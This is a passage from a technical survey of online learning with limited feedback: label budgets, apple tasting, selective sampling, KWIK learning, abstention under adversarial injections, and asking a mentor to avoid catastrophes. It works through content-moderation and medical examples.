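The bound for a fixed budget leads to the same rate. With k questions, the regret against N experts is at most T√(2 ln N / k). If each question costs as much as one mistake, the total cost is at most

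k + T√(2 ln N / k).

More questions increase the first term and reduce the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives

k = (T² ln N / 2)^(1/3).

At this point the second term is twice the first, so the total is 3k, which is of order T^(2/3). With 100 filters and a million posts, the learner asks for about 13,200 answers, and the bound on the total is about 39,600.

At a price of c per question, the best number is k = (T² ln N / (2c²))^(1/3). Solving for c converts a budget into a price:

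c = T√(ln N / 2) / k^(3/2).

This is how much one more question lowers the regret bound. The reduction is about 1.5 mistakes at the platform's 10,000 reviews, 48 at 1,000, and 0.05 at 100,000. A manager has a reason to buy more reviews if each one costs less than that many mistakes would, although these figures come from a worst-case bound, and the sharper version of the bound halves them.

### Apple tasting

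Sometimes an ordinary action reveals the answer with no extra loss. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes the apple-tasting problem, in which a packer tastes each apple before discarding it but sends the others to market untasted. A platform is in the same position if a reviewer checks every flagged post and nobody checks the rest. As before, flagging incurs a loss of 1 for a harmless post and 0 for a harmful one, but it now also reveals whether the post was harmful.

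The function w from the moderation game still works if flagging replaces the review. Flagging is one of the two actions under comparison, so the game is locally observable, and *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places it in the easy class, with regret of order √T for both random and adversarial outcomes. The platform still can't choose how many answers it gets. If it correctly flags the 5 percent of posts that are harmful, its reviewers have to check 50,000 posts, five times the budget.

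This classification compares the learner with a fixed action. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) instead compares it with the best rule in a class of Littlestone dimension d. The paper proves that the best possible regret in the agnostic case lies between √(dT/8) and 3√(dT ln T), so one-sided feedback raises regret by at most a logarithmic factor over full feedback. One-sided feedback makes more difference in the realizable case. With full feedback, the number of mistakes either stays bounded or grows linearly, but with one-sided feedback it can also grow like √T.

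For an example of the √T rate, suppose that exactly one post is harmful and the adversary shows 1,000 different posts, each 1,000 times in a row. With full feedback, the learner leaves everything up until its first mistake, which identifies the harmful post. Under apple tasting, the learner has to flag a post to check it. Checking every post can cause 999 false alarms, and skipping one risks 1,000 misses. If all posts but one are harmful, the learner can flag everything until its first false alarm, so it makes only one mistake. Both classes have Littlestone dimension 1, so that measure cannot distinguish them. Raman and colleagues therefore introduce another measure, the effective width, which depends on how long an adversary can continue if the game ends after a given number of harmful answers.

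Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study the case where the platform has all the posts in advance and can choose the order. In the realizable case, they find four possibilities for the number of mistakes: it stays bounded, grows without limit but at most like log T, grows like √T up to logarithms, or grows linearly. Choosing the order helps greatly with thresholds on a toxicity score. The learner flags posts from the highest score down until the first false alarm, then leaves the rest up, so it makes one mistake. Choosing the order doesn't help with the 1,000 repeated posts, because the learner still has to flag each one to check it.

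### Games with context

A real moderation system sees the post before it decides. Contextual partial monitoring covers this case: the learner sees an input in each round, and its regret is measured against the best action for that input. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation*, show that the rates √T and T^(2/3) still hold, with algorithms that run efficiently for general prediction models. A regression method estimates the outcome probabilities for each input. In hard games, the learner usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. In easy games, it is less likely to pick an action the further that action's estimated loss is above the lowest. With M candidate models, the bounds are of order √(T ln M) for easy games and (T² ln M)^(1/3) for hard ones, times constants that depend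 on the game. The bound for hard games has the same form as the total cost of buying answers at a fixed price. The proofs assume that one of the models is correct and that each outcome is a random draw given the input.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested the easy-game algorithm on a service that answers each question with a cheap language model or pays for a stronger one. This is apple tasting, because only a call to the strong model reveals whether the cheap model's answer agreed with it. On 12,648 questions, their method had a lower average cost than an older one based on confidence bounds. A method that explores first and then commits was also competitive, although its regret grows like T^(2/3), so the easy-game algorithm's better rate mattered little at this horizon. They tuned every method using losses known only in hindsight.

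*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) also extends the theory, to games with infinitely many outcomes and no context. If losses and feedback are linear in the outcome, the rates are still √T for easy games and T^(2/3) for hard ones, even against an adversary. Without this structure, the classification no longer has gaps between rates, because every exponent of T from 1/2 to 1 occurs in some game with infinitely many outcomes, a result the paper cites from Lattimore.

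### Always asking the mentor

When an agent asks a mentor before acting, it can take the mentor's action and get the mentor's payoff. If the mentor is also the benchmark, an agent that asks in every round has no regret. This is the moderation game with c = 0, which belongs to the trivial class. The agent has no reason to ask less under this framework, so a limit on questions has to be added separately, either as a cap or as a requirement, like that of Plaut and colleagues, that the number of queries also be sublinear.

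Adding a positive loss c for each review doesn't necessarily limit the number of questions either. Suppose that c = 1/4 and each post is harmful with probability 1/2. Reviewing every post is the best fixed action, and each post the learner decides alone adds 1/4 to its expected regret. A learner with an expected regret of only 1,000 therefore asks for 996,000 reviews on average, nearly a hundred times the budget. When c is above 1/2 and outcomes are random, each review adds at least c − 1/2 to the expected regret, so low regret does limit the number of reviews. At c = 1, for example, a learner with an expected regret of 10,000 asks for at most 20,000 reviews on average.

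## Choosing which rounds to ask about

A learner that flips a coin to decide whether to ask is as likely to ask about obvious spam as about a borderline post. In selective sampling, the learner makes its own prediction first and asks mainly when that prediction is uncertain. It may then learn more from the same 10,000 reviews, depending on how many posts are borderline.

### The margin rule

Suppose each post comes as a list x of n numerical features, and the answer y is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless. A linear classifier keeps a list w of weights, one per feature, and computes the weighted sum w·x, called the margin. It flags the post if the margin is positive. If the margin is close to zero, a small change in the weights would reverse the decision.

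*Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006) applies this idea to the Perceptron, an algorithm that changes its weights only after a mistake. The paper's version asks with probability b/(b + |w·x|), where b > 0 is a parameter. If it asks and the prediction was wrong, it replaces w with w + yx. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged.

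For example, let b = 0.5, w = (1, −0.5) and x = (0.6, 0.8). The margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the learner flags the post and asks with probability 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. If the reviewer finds the post harmless, the weights become (0.4, −1.3). The same post now has a margin of −0.8, so the learner would leave it up and ask with probability 38 percent. At a margin of 4.5, it would ask with probability 10 percent.

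The rule can skip many questions without weakening the bound on mistakes. Suppose that all inputs have length at most 1 and that some weight vector u of length 1 classifies every post correctly with a margin of at least γ. The squared distance between w and u/γ starts at 1/γ², and each update reduces it by at least 1 + 2|w·x|, so updates after confident mistakes have the largest guaranteed effect. With b = 0.5, the learner asks with probability 1/(1 + 2|w·x|). Multiplying this probability by the reduction shows that each mistake, including those the learner never hears about, reduces the squared distance by at least 1 on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most 1/γ², the same bound as for a Perceptron that sees every answer. For γ = 0.1, the bound is 100 mistakes.

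Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could not find an upper bound on the number of questions, and a lower bound shows that the number can be large. The learner makes at most 1/γ² updates, and each adds at most 1 to the squared length of w, so no margin exceeds 1/γ. At γ = 0.1, the learner therefore asks with probability at least 0.5/10.5 in every round. Over a million rounds, that is at least about 47,600 questions on average, nearly five times the platform's budget. Asking at random at this minimum rate would give a bound of 2,100 mistakes, compared with 100 for the margin rule, but the margin rule may ask far more often than the minimum.

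In their experiments on 40,000 Reuters news stories and 50 topics, the margin rule classified better than random asking at each of seven query rates between 29 and 72 percent, though its advantage shrank as the rate rose. To reach a fixed accuracy, the margin rule needed about 60 percent of the answers, while a variant that also tracks correlations between features needed 9 percent.

### Asking when the learner could be wrong

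A large margin is unreliable if the learner has seen few similar posts. Dekel, Gentile and Sridharan (2012), in *Selective Sampling and Active Learning from Single and Multiple Teachers*, therefore compare the margin with an estimate of its error. An adversary may choose the posts, but the mentor's answers are random. The mentor calls a post x harmful with probability (1 + u·x)/2, where u is an unknown vector. If the true margin u·x is 0.5, the mentor answers "harmful" 75 percent of the time.

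The learner estimates u by a form of linear regression on the answers it has received. It also computes a threshold θ such that, with high probability, the estimated margin is always within θ of the true one. It asks whenever the estimated margin lies between −θ and θ. The threshold is large for posts unlike those it has asked about, and shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m after m questions about similar posts.

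If the learner doesn't ask, its prediction almost certainly has the right sign, so it adds nothing to the regret, which here compares the learner with the best prediction given u. If it asks and has the wrong sign, the expected excess loss is the size of the true margin. Let T(ε) be the number of posts whose true margin is at most ε in size. Together, these add at most εT(ε) to the regret. For the remaining posts, a wrong sign means that the estimation error is at least as large as the true margin, so the excess loss is at most the squared error divided by ε. The squared errors in the rounds with a question add up to only about n log T. Up to constants and a term for the confidence level, the result for every ε is

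regret ≤ εT(ε) + n log T / ε,

questions ≤ T(ε) + n² log² T / ε².

The learner doesn't need to know T(ε) or choose ε. If no post has a true margin below some fixed ε, both bounds grow only like powers of log T.

The constants are large, however. Suppose the same post appears a million times and is harmful 75 percent of the time. At 99 percent confidence, the formula for θ makes the learner ask about 2,800 times, although counting the answers would show that the post is usually harmful after about 150. In their experiments, Dekel and colleagues replaced most of the formula with a tunable parameter.

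### How noise determines the number of questions

The Tsybakov noise condition is a standard way to describe how many posts are borderline. It requires the share of posts with a true margin of at most ε to be no more than a constant times ε^α. At α = 0, every post can be a coin toss, and a larger α means fewer borderline posts.

Under this condition, T(ε) is about Tε^α, so the two terms of the regret bound are equal when ε is about T^(−1/(α+2)). At this ε, the regret is of order T^(1/(α+2)) and the number of questions is of order T^(2/(α+2)), ignoring logarithms and the number of features.

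For posts with a single toxicity score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, Castro and colleagues use an equivalent parameter κ, where α = 1/(κ − 1). At a distance s from the true threshold, the probability that a post is harmful differs from 1/2 by about s^(κ−1). When κ = 2, this probability changes steadily across the threshold, and as κ approaches 1, the change becomes closer to a sudden jump.

Fewer borderline posts also help a learner that asks at random. Cavallanti, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile's *Learning noisy linear classifiers via adaptive and selective sampling* gives an average regret of order k^(−(α+1)/(α+2)) for a learner that uses k answers without choosing them. A fair comparison with a learner that chooses its questions uses the same noise and the same number of questions. With all constants set to 1, the rates give these orders of magnitude for a million posts.

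| κ | α | Questions | Regret when choosing | Regret when asking at random |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ∞ | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1,000 | 32 | 5,620 |
| 1.25 | 4 | 100 | 10 | 21,500 |

With the platform's budget of 10,000 questions and κ = 2, choosing which rounds to ask about reduces the regret by a factor of about 20. Reaching an average regret of 1 percent takes on the order of 100 chosen questions or 1,000 random ones. At κ = 1.5, it takes about 22 chosen questions or 464 random ones. The advantage of choosing disappears as κ grows. Dekel and colleagues note that, under this condition, no learner can generally improve on their rate in the number of questions.

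*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) considers a learner with a third action, abstaining, and aims for sublinear regret with a number of questions that grows only like log T. Abstaining is attractive because borderline posts use up questions even though it hardly matters whether the learner flags them or leaves them. If abstaining incurs a little less loss than guessing at random, the learner can set these posts aside instead of working out which answer is slightly more likely.

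### Several mentors

Mentors may also differ in what they know. In a second model, Dekel and colleagues give each mentor a separate vector u and treat the size of the mentor's true margin on a post as the mentor's confidence, which the learner can't see. The mentors answer only "harmful" or "harmless", so the learner has to infer which mentors know about which kinds of post. The learner is compared with the average judgement of the mentors whose confidence is within a tolerance τ of the highest.

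The simpler of their two algorithms asks every mentor if a plausible change in who counts as confident would reverse the prediction or bring it close to a tie, and otherwise asks none. The other keeps a separate θ for each mentor and asks only those who seem confident about the post. The bounds for both contain an extra term for posts on which a slight shift in the mentors' margins would change the benchmark's sign, or nearly do so.

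The second algorithm was tested on 119,507 pairs of search queries and web pages. Linear classifiers trained on different queries stood in for the mentors. With five mentors who had separate areas of knowledge, the best mentor erred on 19.9 percent of the pairs and a majority vote on 16.7 percent. The algorithm erred on slightly less than 16 percent and needed each mentor's answer on about 1 percent of the pairs. With 100 mentors, it did about as well as a majority vote. Asking each of the 100 for answers on about 1 percent of the pairs still amounts to about one answer per pair on average, which is a large budget for the moderation platform. The algorithm also assumes that mentors are linear, which was true of the simulated mentors but may not be true of real reviewers.

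*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) studies the related problem of learning to pass each input to one of several predictors. Standard training methods check how well every predictor does on every input, so the number of checks grows linearly with T. The paper's method needs about √T checks in the realizable case, and a sharper analysis lowers this to a power of log T.

### Adaptive asking with N experts

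Even if the moderation platform knows nothing about a post's features, it can measure uncertainty by how much its 100 filters disagree. Let A be the share of Hedge's total weight on filters that would flag the post. Castro and colleagues looked for the smallest probability of asking, q, that preserves the regret bound that Hedge has with full feedback.

Suppose the post is harmless. Hedge flags it with probability A, so its expected loss is A. If the learner asks with probability q and divides the observed losses by q, the total weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − A + A·exp(−η/q) whenever it asks. For the usual proof to work, the expected loss plus 1/η times the expected change in the logarithm of the total weight must be at most η/8:

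A + (q/η) · ln(1 − A + A·exp(−η/q)) ≤ η/8.

When η is small, the left side is approximately ηA(1 − A)/(2q), so q has to be at least 4A(1 − A). Exchanging A and 1 − A gives the condition for a harmful post, which leads to the same value. To cover the approximation error, the practical rule adds a small constant:

q = min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1).

With 100 filters and a million rounds, η is about 0.006. The learner always asks when the weight is evenly split, asks 36 percent of the time when the split is 90 to 10, and asks about 4 percent of the time when it is 99 to 1. Its expected regret is at most 1,517, the same bound as for a learner that sees all million answers.

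If one filter is perfect, the learner can follow the majority and ask even less often. If a share s of the surviving filters disagrees with the majority and turns out to be right, an answer reduces the base-2 logarithm of the number of survivors by log₂(1/s). Asking with probability 1/log₂(1/s) therefore reduces the logarithm by an average of 1 per mistake, so the expected number of mistakes is at most log₂ N. When one filter out of 100 disagrees with the rest, the learner asks 15 percent of the time. The argument has the same form as the one for the margin rule.

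Without a perfect filter, the number of questions depends on how quickly one filter pulls ahead. Suppose the best filter's expected loss is lower than every other filter's by at least Δ in each round. Castro and colleagues prove that the expected number of questions is then at most

50/(ηΔ²) · ln(N ln T / η) + 3ηT + 1,

which grows like √T/Δ² up to logarithms. At a million rounds, this bound is of little use. Even for Δ = 1, the largest possible gap, it allows about 120,000 questions, and for Δ below about 0.32 it exceeds one question per round. The √T growth becomes valuable at longer horizons. For a trillion rounds and Δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.6 percent of the rounds.

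Their simulation suggests that the rule does much better than this. It used 50,000 rounds and 225 filters, each of which flagged every post above its own threshold. The thresholds were evenly spaced, and the best was 1/2. Castro and colleagues averaged 500 runs for κ = 2 and for κ = 1.5. At κ = 2, the answers are so noisy that even the best filter errs on 37.5 percent of the posts. The selective learner's regret was only slightly higher than that of a learner with full feedback, and it asked far fewer than 50,000 questions, especially at κ = 1.5. As it asked more questions, its average regret fell at about the best possible rate for a learner that chooses its questions, even though it was not given κ.

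The theorem cannot explain this result. At κ = 2, moving the threshold from 1/2 to the next filter's value adds only one error in about 100,000 posts, so Δ is tiny and the bound on the number of questions is far greater than 50,000. But neighbouring filters disagree only about posts whose scores fall between their thresholds. Once most of the weight is on filters with thresholds near 1/2, the learner can skip nearly all posts with scores outside that range without knowing which of those filters is best.

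### Why the worst case does not improve

Choosing which posts to ask about does not help if every post is equally uncertain. In the lower bound for label-efficient prediction, the two filters disagree about every post and no post is more informative than another, so the bound of 0.14 · T/√k applies to any learner with k questions, however it chooses them. To match Hedge's full-feedback guarantee for two filters, about 0.59√T, a learner needs to ask in at least 5.6 percent of the rounds, whatever the horizon.

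The adaptive rule keeps its regret bound in this case by asking about every post until one filter does better than the others. If the platform has a hard cap on reviews, an adversary could use them all up by sending 10,000 borderline posts on the first day. The regret guarantees for selective sampling don't carry over to a learner that has to stop asking early. Random asking at a fixed rate spreads the questions over the whole horizon, whatever the posts look like.

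### Imitating a mentor through regression

Linear classifiers and lists of filters are too simple for many tasks. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) extends the confidence-based rule to any class of models for which a good online regression method exists. Its algorithm, SAGE, considers all models that fit the past answers about as well as its current one. When there are two possible actions, it asks the mentor when one of these models could reverse the current prediction. It updates its model only after asking.

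Let S be the regression method's own regret, measured in squared error. For a class of M models, S is typically about ln M. Up to constants and logarithms, SAGE satisfies

regret ≤ εT(ε) + S/ε,

questions ≤ T(ε) + S·E/ε²

for every ε. The proof of the regret bound is the same as in the linear case. The new quantity E is the eluder dimension of the class. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of inputs on which a model can agree with the truth on all the earlier inputs and still differ clearly on the next. It is of order n for linear models, but can be as large as M − 1 for a list of M models. With 1,000 models and no true margin below 0.5, the regret is of order 14, but the bound on the number of questions can reach about 27,600.

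Some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Sekhari and colleagues construct a class of √T models for which any learner that asks fewer than √T questions has regret of at least √T in some case, even though every true margin is large. Most answers rule out only one possibility, as in a search for one harmful post among 1,000. So even when answers are clear, choosing which rounds to ask about saves questions only if each answer also gives information about other inputs.

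Their second algorithm, RAVIOLI, applies the same test to imitation learning, where the learner's action also determines the next situation. Each episode has H steps, and the learner tries to do as well as the policy behind the mentor's noisy advice. It acts first and then decides whether to ask what the mentor would have done. The regret and the number of questions are at most

regret ≤ H · T(ε) + H · S/ε²,

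questions ≤ H · T(ε) + H · S·E/ε²,

with S, S·E and T(ε) now summed over the H steps. The factor H appears because one wrong action can spoil the rest of an episode.

Here T(ε) counts only borderline situations that the mentor's policy would have reached. For example, a human driver may not know what to do in a skid, but this doesn't weaken the bound if a good driver would never get into one. When advice is noisy, the learner needs to be able to ask questions during learning. Sekhari and colleagues construct a problem in which a learner that has only recorded demonstrations needs on the order of 2^H of them, or about a billion for H = 30.

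They tested the method on Cart Pole, a simulation in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The method learned more slowly than DAgger, a standard imitation algorithm that asks at every step, but it asked far fewer questions. With one, two, three and five mentors, it also outperformed a version of itself that asked at every step and received the same noisy advice. When that version received perfect advice instead, the method outperformed it only with a single mentor.

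The test was small, partly because the rule for asking is hard to compute. The rule requires searching all the models that fit the past answers, which can be intractable beyond simple classes such as linear models. Sekhari and colleagues used a neural network with four hidden neurons and approximated the search by retraining the network at each step. The theoretical guarantees don't cover this approximation.

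## How many questions it takes to make few or no mistakes

Selective sampling keeps the expected number of mistakes low, but the learner can still be wrong whenever it doesn't ask. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that has to be right every time it answers. In their model, KWIK, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and it sees the true answer only in the second case. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within a tolerance ε of the true value. A run fails if any answer is wrong, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. An adversary may choose the inputs, but one of the learner's rules has to be correct throughout. On the moderation platform, "I don't know" means sending a post to a reviewer before publication, so each such reply counts as one question.

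Li and colleagues designed the model for agents whose choices determine what they observe next. In their example, an agent repeatedly crosses a small network by one of three routes. The cost of each link is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. After taking the middle route, which costs 13, an agent that guesses weights to fit its observations may estimate that the other two routes cost 14. It then keeps taking the middle route and never learns that the top one costs 12. A KWIK learner instead works out which link costs follow from those it has already seen. It can't work out the cost of one link on the top route, so the agent tries that route and finds that it costs less. With n features and no noise, the learner says "I don't know" at most n times, because the features of each unknown link must be linearly independent of those of the links it has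 already seen.

### Eliminating one rule at a time

With a finite list of N rules, the learner needs to ask only when the surviving rules disagree. As in the earlier case of 100 filters with a perfect one among them, each question eliminates at least one rule, so N − 1 questions are enough to avoid all mistakes.

With N thresholds on a line, the learner can be forced to ask N − 1 questions. Suppose five filters flag posts with a toxicity score of at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. The adversary first shows a post with score 1. Only the first filter flags it, so the learner has to ask. The post is harmless, which eliminates only that filter. A harmless post with score 2 then eliminates the second filter, and so on, until only the fifth remains after four questions. The learner could not safely skip any of them, because the remaining filters disagreed about each post. With a million thresholds,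 the same sequence takes 999,999 questions, about 100 times the platform's budget.

The halving algorithm, which follows the majority and sees every answer, makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or 19 for a million thresholds. It makes even fewer on the sequence above, because the majority is right every time until only two filters are left. The KWIK learner asks almost all its questions to avoid errors that a majority vote would not have made.

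The gap is large for other simple classes too. Suppose a rule flags a post if it has every feature on a list drawn from n yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses when uncertain makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million questions.

Noisy answers increase the number of questions needed. To estimate the share of harmful posts to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner needs (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) questions, or about 1,060 for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. For a weighted sum of n features, noise raises the known bound from n questions to order n³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and ε = 0.1, the bound rises from ten questions to something on the order of ten million.

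### The price of one fewer mistake

Allowing a single mistake can eliminate most of the questions a learner has to ask. In the earlier search for one harmful post among 1,000, a learner may have to ask about 999 posts if it must never be wrong, but none if it is allowed one mistake. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, worked out this trade-off between mistakes and questions for any finite list of rules.

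With one permitted mistake, their learner follows the majority of the surviving rules if fewer than √N are in the minority, and otherwise it asks. Each question therefore eliminates at least √N rules, so the learner asks at most √N questions before the first mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than √N rules, which the learner can eliminate one at a time with at most √N more questions, for a total of at most 2√N. Adjusting the cut-off as rules are eliminated lowers this total to about √(2N).

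With m permitted mistakes, the first cut-off is N^(m/(m+1)). The learner then asks at most N^(1/(m+1)) questions before its first mistake, and the same number between each mistake and the next, so

questions ≤ (m + 1) · N^(1/(m+1)).

Sayedi and colleagues point out the link to the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The arithmetic is the same with m + 1 eggs and N floors.

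### The extended Littlestone dimension

The formula depends only on the number of rules, although some classes are much easier than others of the same size. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the exact number for each class. For a set V of rules, let E(V, m) be the largest total of questions and mistakes that an adversary can force on a deterministic learner that may make at most m mistakes. If V contains a single rule, E is zero. Otherwise, for a finite set and m ≥ 1,

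E(V, m) = 1 + max min{E(V₁, m − 1), E(V₂, m)}.

The adversary chooses a post on which the rules disagree. This splits V into two parts, and the adversary decides which to call V₁ and which V₂. If the learner guesses in favour of V₂, the adversary makes V₁ correct and the learner has one fewer mistake left. If the learner asks, the adversary makes V₂ correct. The learner picks whichever option leads to the smaller total. When m = 0, the learner can only ask, and the adversary keeps the harder part. E is then the exact KWIK bound for yes-or-no answers without noise. Li and colleagues had left open whether some dimension of a class could determine such bounds.

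For thresholds, the adversary can split the rules at any point. Let F(t, m) be the smallest number of thresholds with which it can force a total of t questions and mistakes. Then

F(t, m) = F(t − 1, m − 1) + F(t − 1, m),

with F(0, m) = 1 and F(t, 0) = t + 1. This is the recursion behind Pascal's triangle, and its solution is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(t, 0) to C(t, m + 1). For N thresholds, E is the largest t for which this sum is at most N. Zhang and Chaudhuri also prove that no other class of N rules has a higher value, so thresholds are the worst case.

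| Permitted mistakes | Bound on questions from the formula, N = 1,000,000 | Worst-case questions plus mistakes, N = 1,000,000 | Worst-case questions plus mistakes, N = 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 99 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,413 | 13 |
| 2 | 300 | 181 | 8 |
| 3 | 126 | 70 | 7 |
| 5 | 60 | 31 | 6 |
| 19 | 39 | 19 | 6 |

With 10,000 reviews, the platform cannot guarantee zero mistakes on a million thresholds, but it has far more reviews than it needs if one mistake is allowed. After the first few allowed mistakes, allowing another only slightly reduces the number of reviews needed.

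These bounds require the learner to find out about its mistakes. In both papers, the learner sees the answer in every round, although the algorithms need it only after a question or a mistake. A platform that gets feedback only from its reviewers could misjudge a post without noticing, and an adversary could repeat that post in every remaining round.

For some infinite classes, no finite number of questions can guarantee even one fewer mistake. Suppose at most ten posts are harmful among an unlimited supply of different ones. A learner allowed ten mistakes needs no questions, but if it is allowed only nine, no finite number is enough, because after the ninth mistake any new post could be the tenth harmful one. For thresholds with unlimited precision, E is infinite however many mistakes the learner is allowed.

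Something similar happens when no rule is perfect. Suppose the best filter is wrong about at most ℓ different posts. A learner that may make fewer than ℓ mistakes can run out of them while exceptions remain, and then it has to ask about every new post, even if it started with only one filter. When m is at least ℓ, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on questions and mistakes together is

e(m + 1) · N^(1/(m+1−ℓ)).

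With 100 filters and ℓ = 10, the bound is about 2,990 questions if ten mistakes are allowed and 164 if twelve are allowed, but there is no bound if only nine are allowed.

### Abstaining on injected inputs

The threshold example depends on an adversary that controls every post. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of clean inputs, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, into which an adversary can inject any number of others. Some rule in the class labels every input correctly, including the injected ones. The learner may abstain on any input but never learns which were clean. All its mistakes count against it, but only its abstentions on clean inputs do.

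Under these assumptions, a learner of thresholds can avoid mistakes with few abstentions on clean posts. It abstains only if the score lies between the highest score it knows to be harmless and the lowest it knows to be harmful. After n clean posts, the newest can fall in this gap only if it is the closest to the threshold on its side. At most two of the n posts meet this condition, and clean posts arrive in random order, so the probability is at most 2/n. Summing over T posts gives at most about 2 ln T abstentions on clean posts on average, or 28 for a million posts, compared with 999,999 questions when the adversary picks every post.

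Zero mistakes is still too strict a goal for most classes. Suppose harmful posts are those with scores in some unknown interval. Until the learner sees a harmful post, the interval could be narrow enough to contain only the next new score, so a learner that must never be wrong has to abstain on every new score. Goel and colleagues therefore permit some mistakes and measure uncertainty by the probability that the surviving rules could still label a few fresh clean inputs in every possible way. When the learner knows the clean distribution, their algorithm on average makes at most d² ln T mistakes and abstains on at most 6d clean inputs, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, that is about 1,380 mistakes and 60 abstentions.

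Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved both numbers. Let ρⱼ be the probability that j fresh clean inputs could receive every combination of labels. Their learner tracks the single quantity

Θ = ρ₀ + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + β^d ρ_d,

where β > 0 is a parameter. For each new input, it computes what Θ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, which limits the number of mistakes to d ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3).

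The learner abstains only if the two values add up to more than 1.5Θ. Their sum is at most Θ plus an amount that averages no more than Θ/β over clean inputs. By Markov's inequality, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most 2/β. Setting β = T gives at most two abstentions on clean inputs on average over the whole horizon, and about 480 mistakes for d = 10.

Not knowing the clean distribution makes the problem much harder. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, with both errors growing like T^(3/4) when balanced. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible rate against an adversary that fixes its injections in advance. If A is the number of clean abstentions, the number of mistakes is of order

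dT/A.

When mistakes and clean abstentions are balanced, there are about √(dT) of each, leaving out constants, or about 3,200 for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. With 10,000 clean abstentions and d = 1, there are on the order of 100 mistakes. Random asking also has a bound of the form dT/k when one rule is perfect, but in that bound d is the Littlestone dimension, which is infinite for thresholds.

The lower bound uses the learner's uncertainty about which part of the stream is clean, an idea that Blanchard and colleagues credit to Edelman and Goel. Roughly, suppose the stream consists of T/b blocks. In each block, b posts come from b unfamiliar candidates, exactly one of which is harmful. Only one block, chosen at random, is clean. A learner that answers everywhere makes on the order of one mistake per block, or T/b in total, while one that abstains everywhere uses b clean abstentions, and the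 product of these two numbers is T.

When the distribution is unknown and the adversary can react to earlier clean inputs, guarantees are known only for certain classes, such as linear classifiers. For p features, Blanchard and colleagues' bounds include a term of order p⁵ ln⁵ T. For T = 1 million rounds, ln⁵ T alone is about 500,000, so the bounds are vacuous even with two features. Yu and Blanchard leave open whether sublinear error is possible against such an adversary for every class of finite VC dimension.

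These abstention counts are not query budgets, because an abstention doesn't always lead to a question. Yu and Blanchard suggest that it could trigger either a human review or a cautious default that needs no reviewer. If it triggers a review, injected posts also use up the budget, as borderline posts do in selective sampling. The feedback differs too. A learner that relies on a mentor gets the answer only after asking, whereas Blanchard and colleagues' main algorithms always get it, and their version with less feedback gets it only after making a prediction.

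### Zero mistakes as a standard of safety

A learner can feasibly avoid all mistakes when it has a short list of rules and one of them is perfect. With larger classes, it may have to ask about nearly every input. If no rule is perfect, an answer can be wrong even when all the remaining rules agree on it. Allowing one mistake greatly reduces the number of questions needed, but the adversary can choose where that mistake happens. It might be a wrongly deleted post on a moderation platform or a fatal dose in a hospital.

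Most of the 999,999 questions in the threshold example separate rules that differ by a millionth of the range of scores. If errors that close to the threshold do little harm, the learner doesn't need to rule out all such errors. The KWIK model already allows small errors in numerical answers through the tolerance ε, but it has no equivalent for yes-or-no answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, supply one by assuming that the harm from copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

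## Why few questions are not enough when one mistake can be final

With 100 filters and 10,000 questions, label-efficient prediction keeps the average regret to about 1.5 percent, but a low average is not enough if a single wrong drug dose can kill a patient. Plaut and colleagues call any irreparable error a catastrophe, whether it is a vehicle crash or a serious medical error. Their agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T rounds without one.

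### The survival model

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that looks at a million X-rays and decides for each one whether to order a biopsy or send the patient home. It can ask a doctor about 10,000 of them.

1. The environment presents an input xₜ, a point in n-dimensional space. Its coordinates could be the size and density of a spot on the X-ray.
2. The agent chooses an action or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows the action it would take, and the agent takes that action.
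3. The action aₜ has a payoff μₜ(xₜ, aₜ) between 0 and 1. This is the chance that no catastrophe happens in this round, given that none has happened before.

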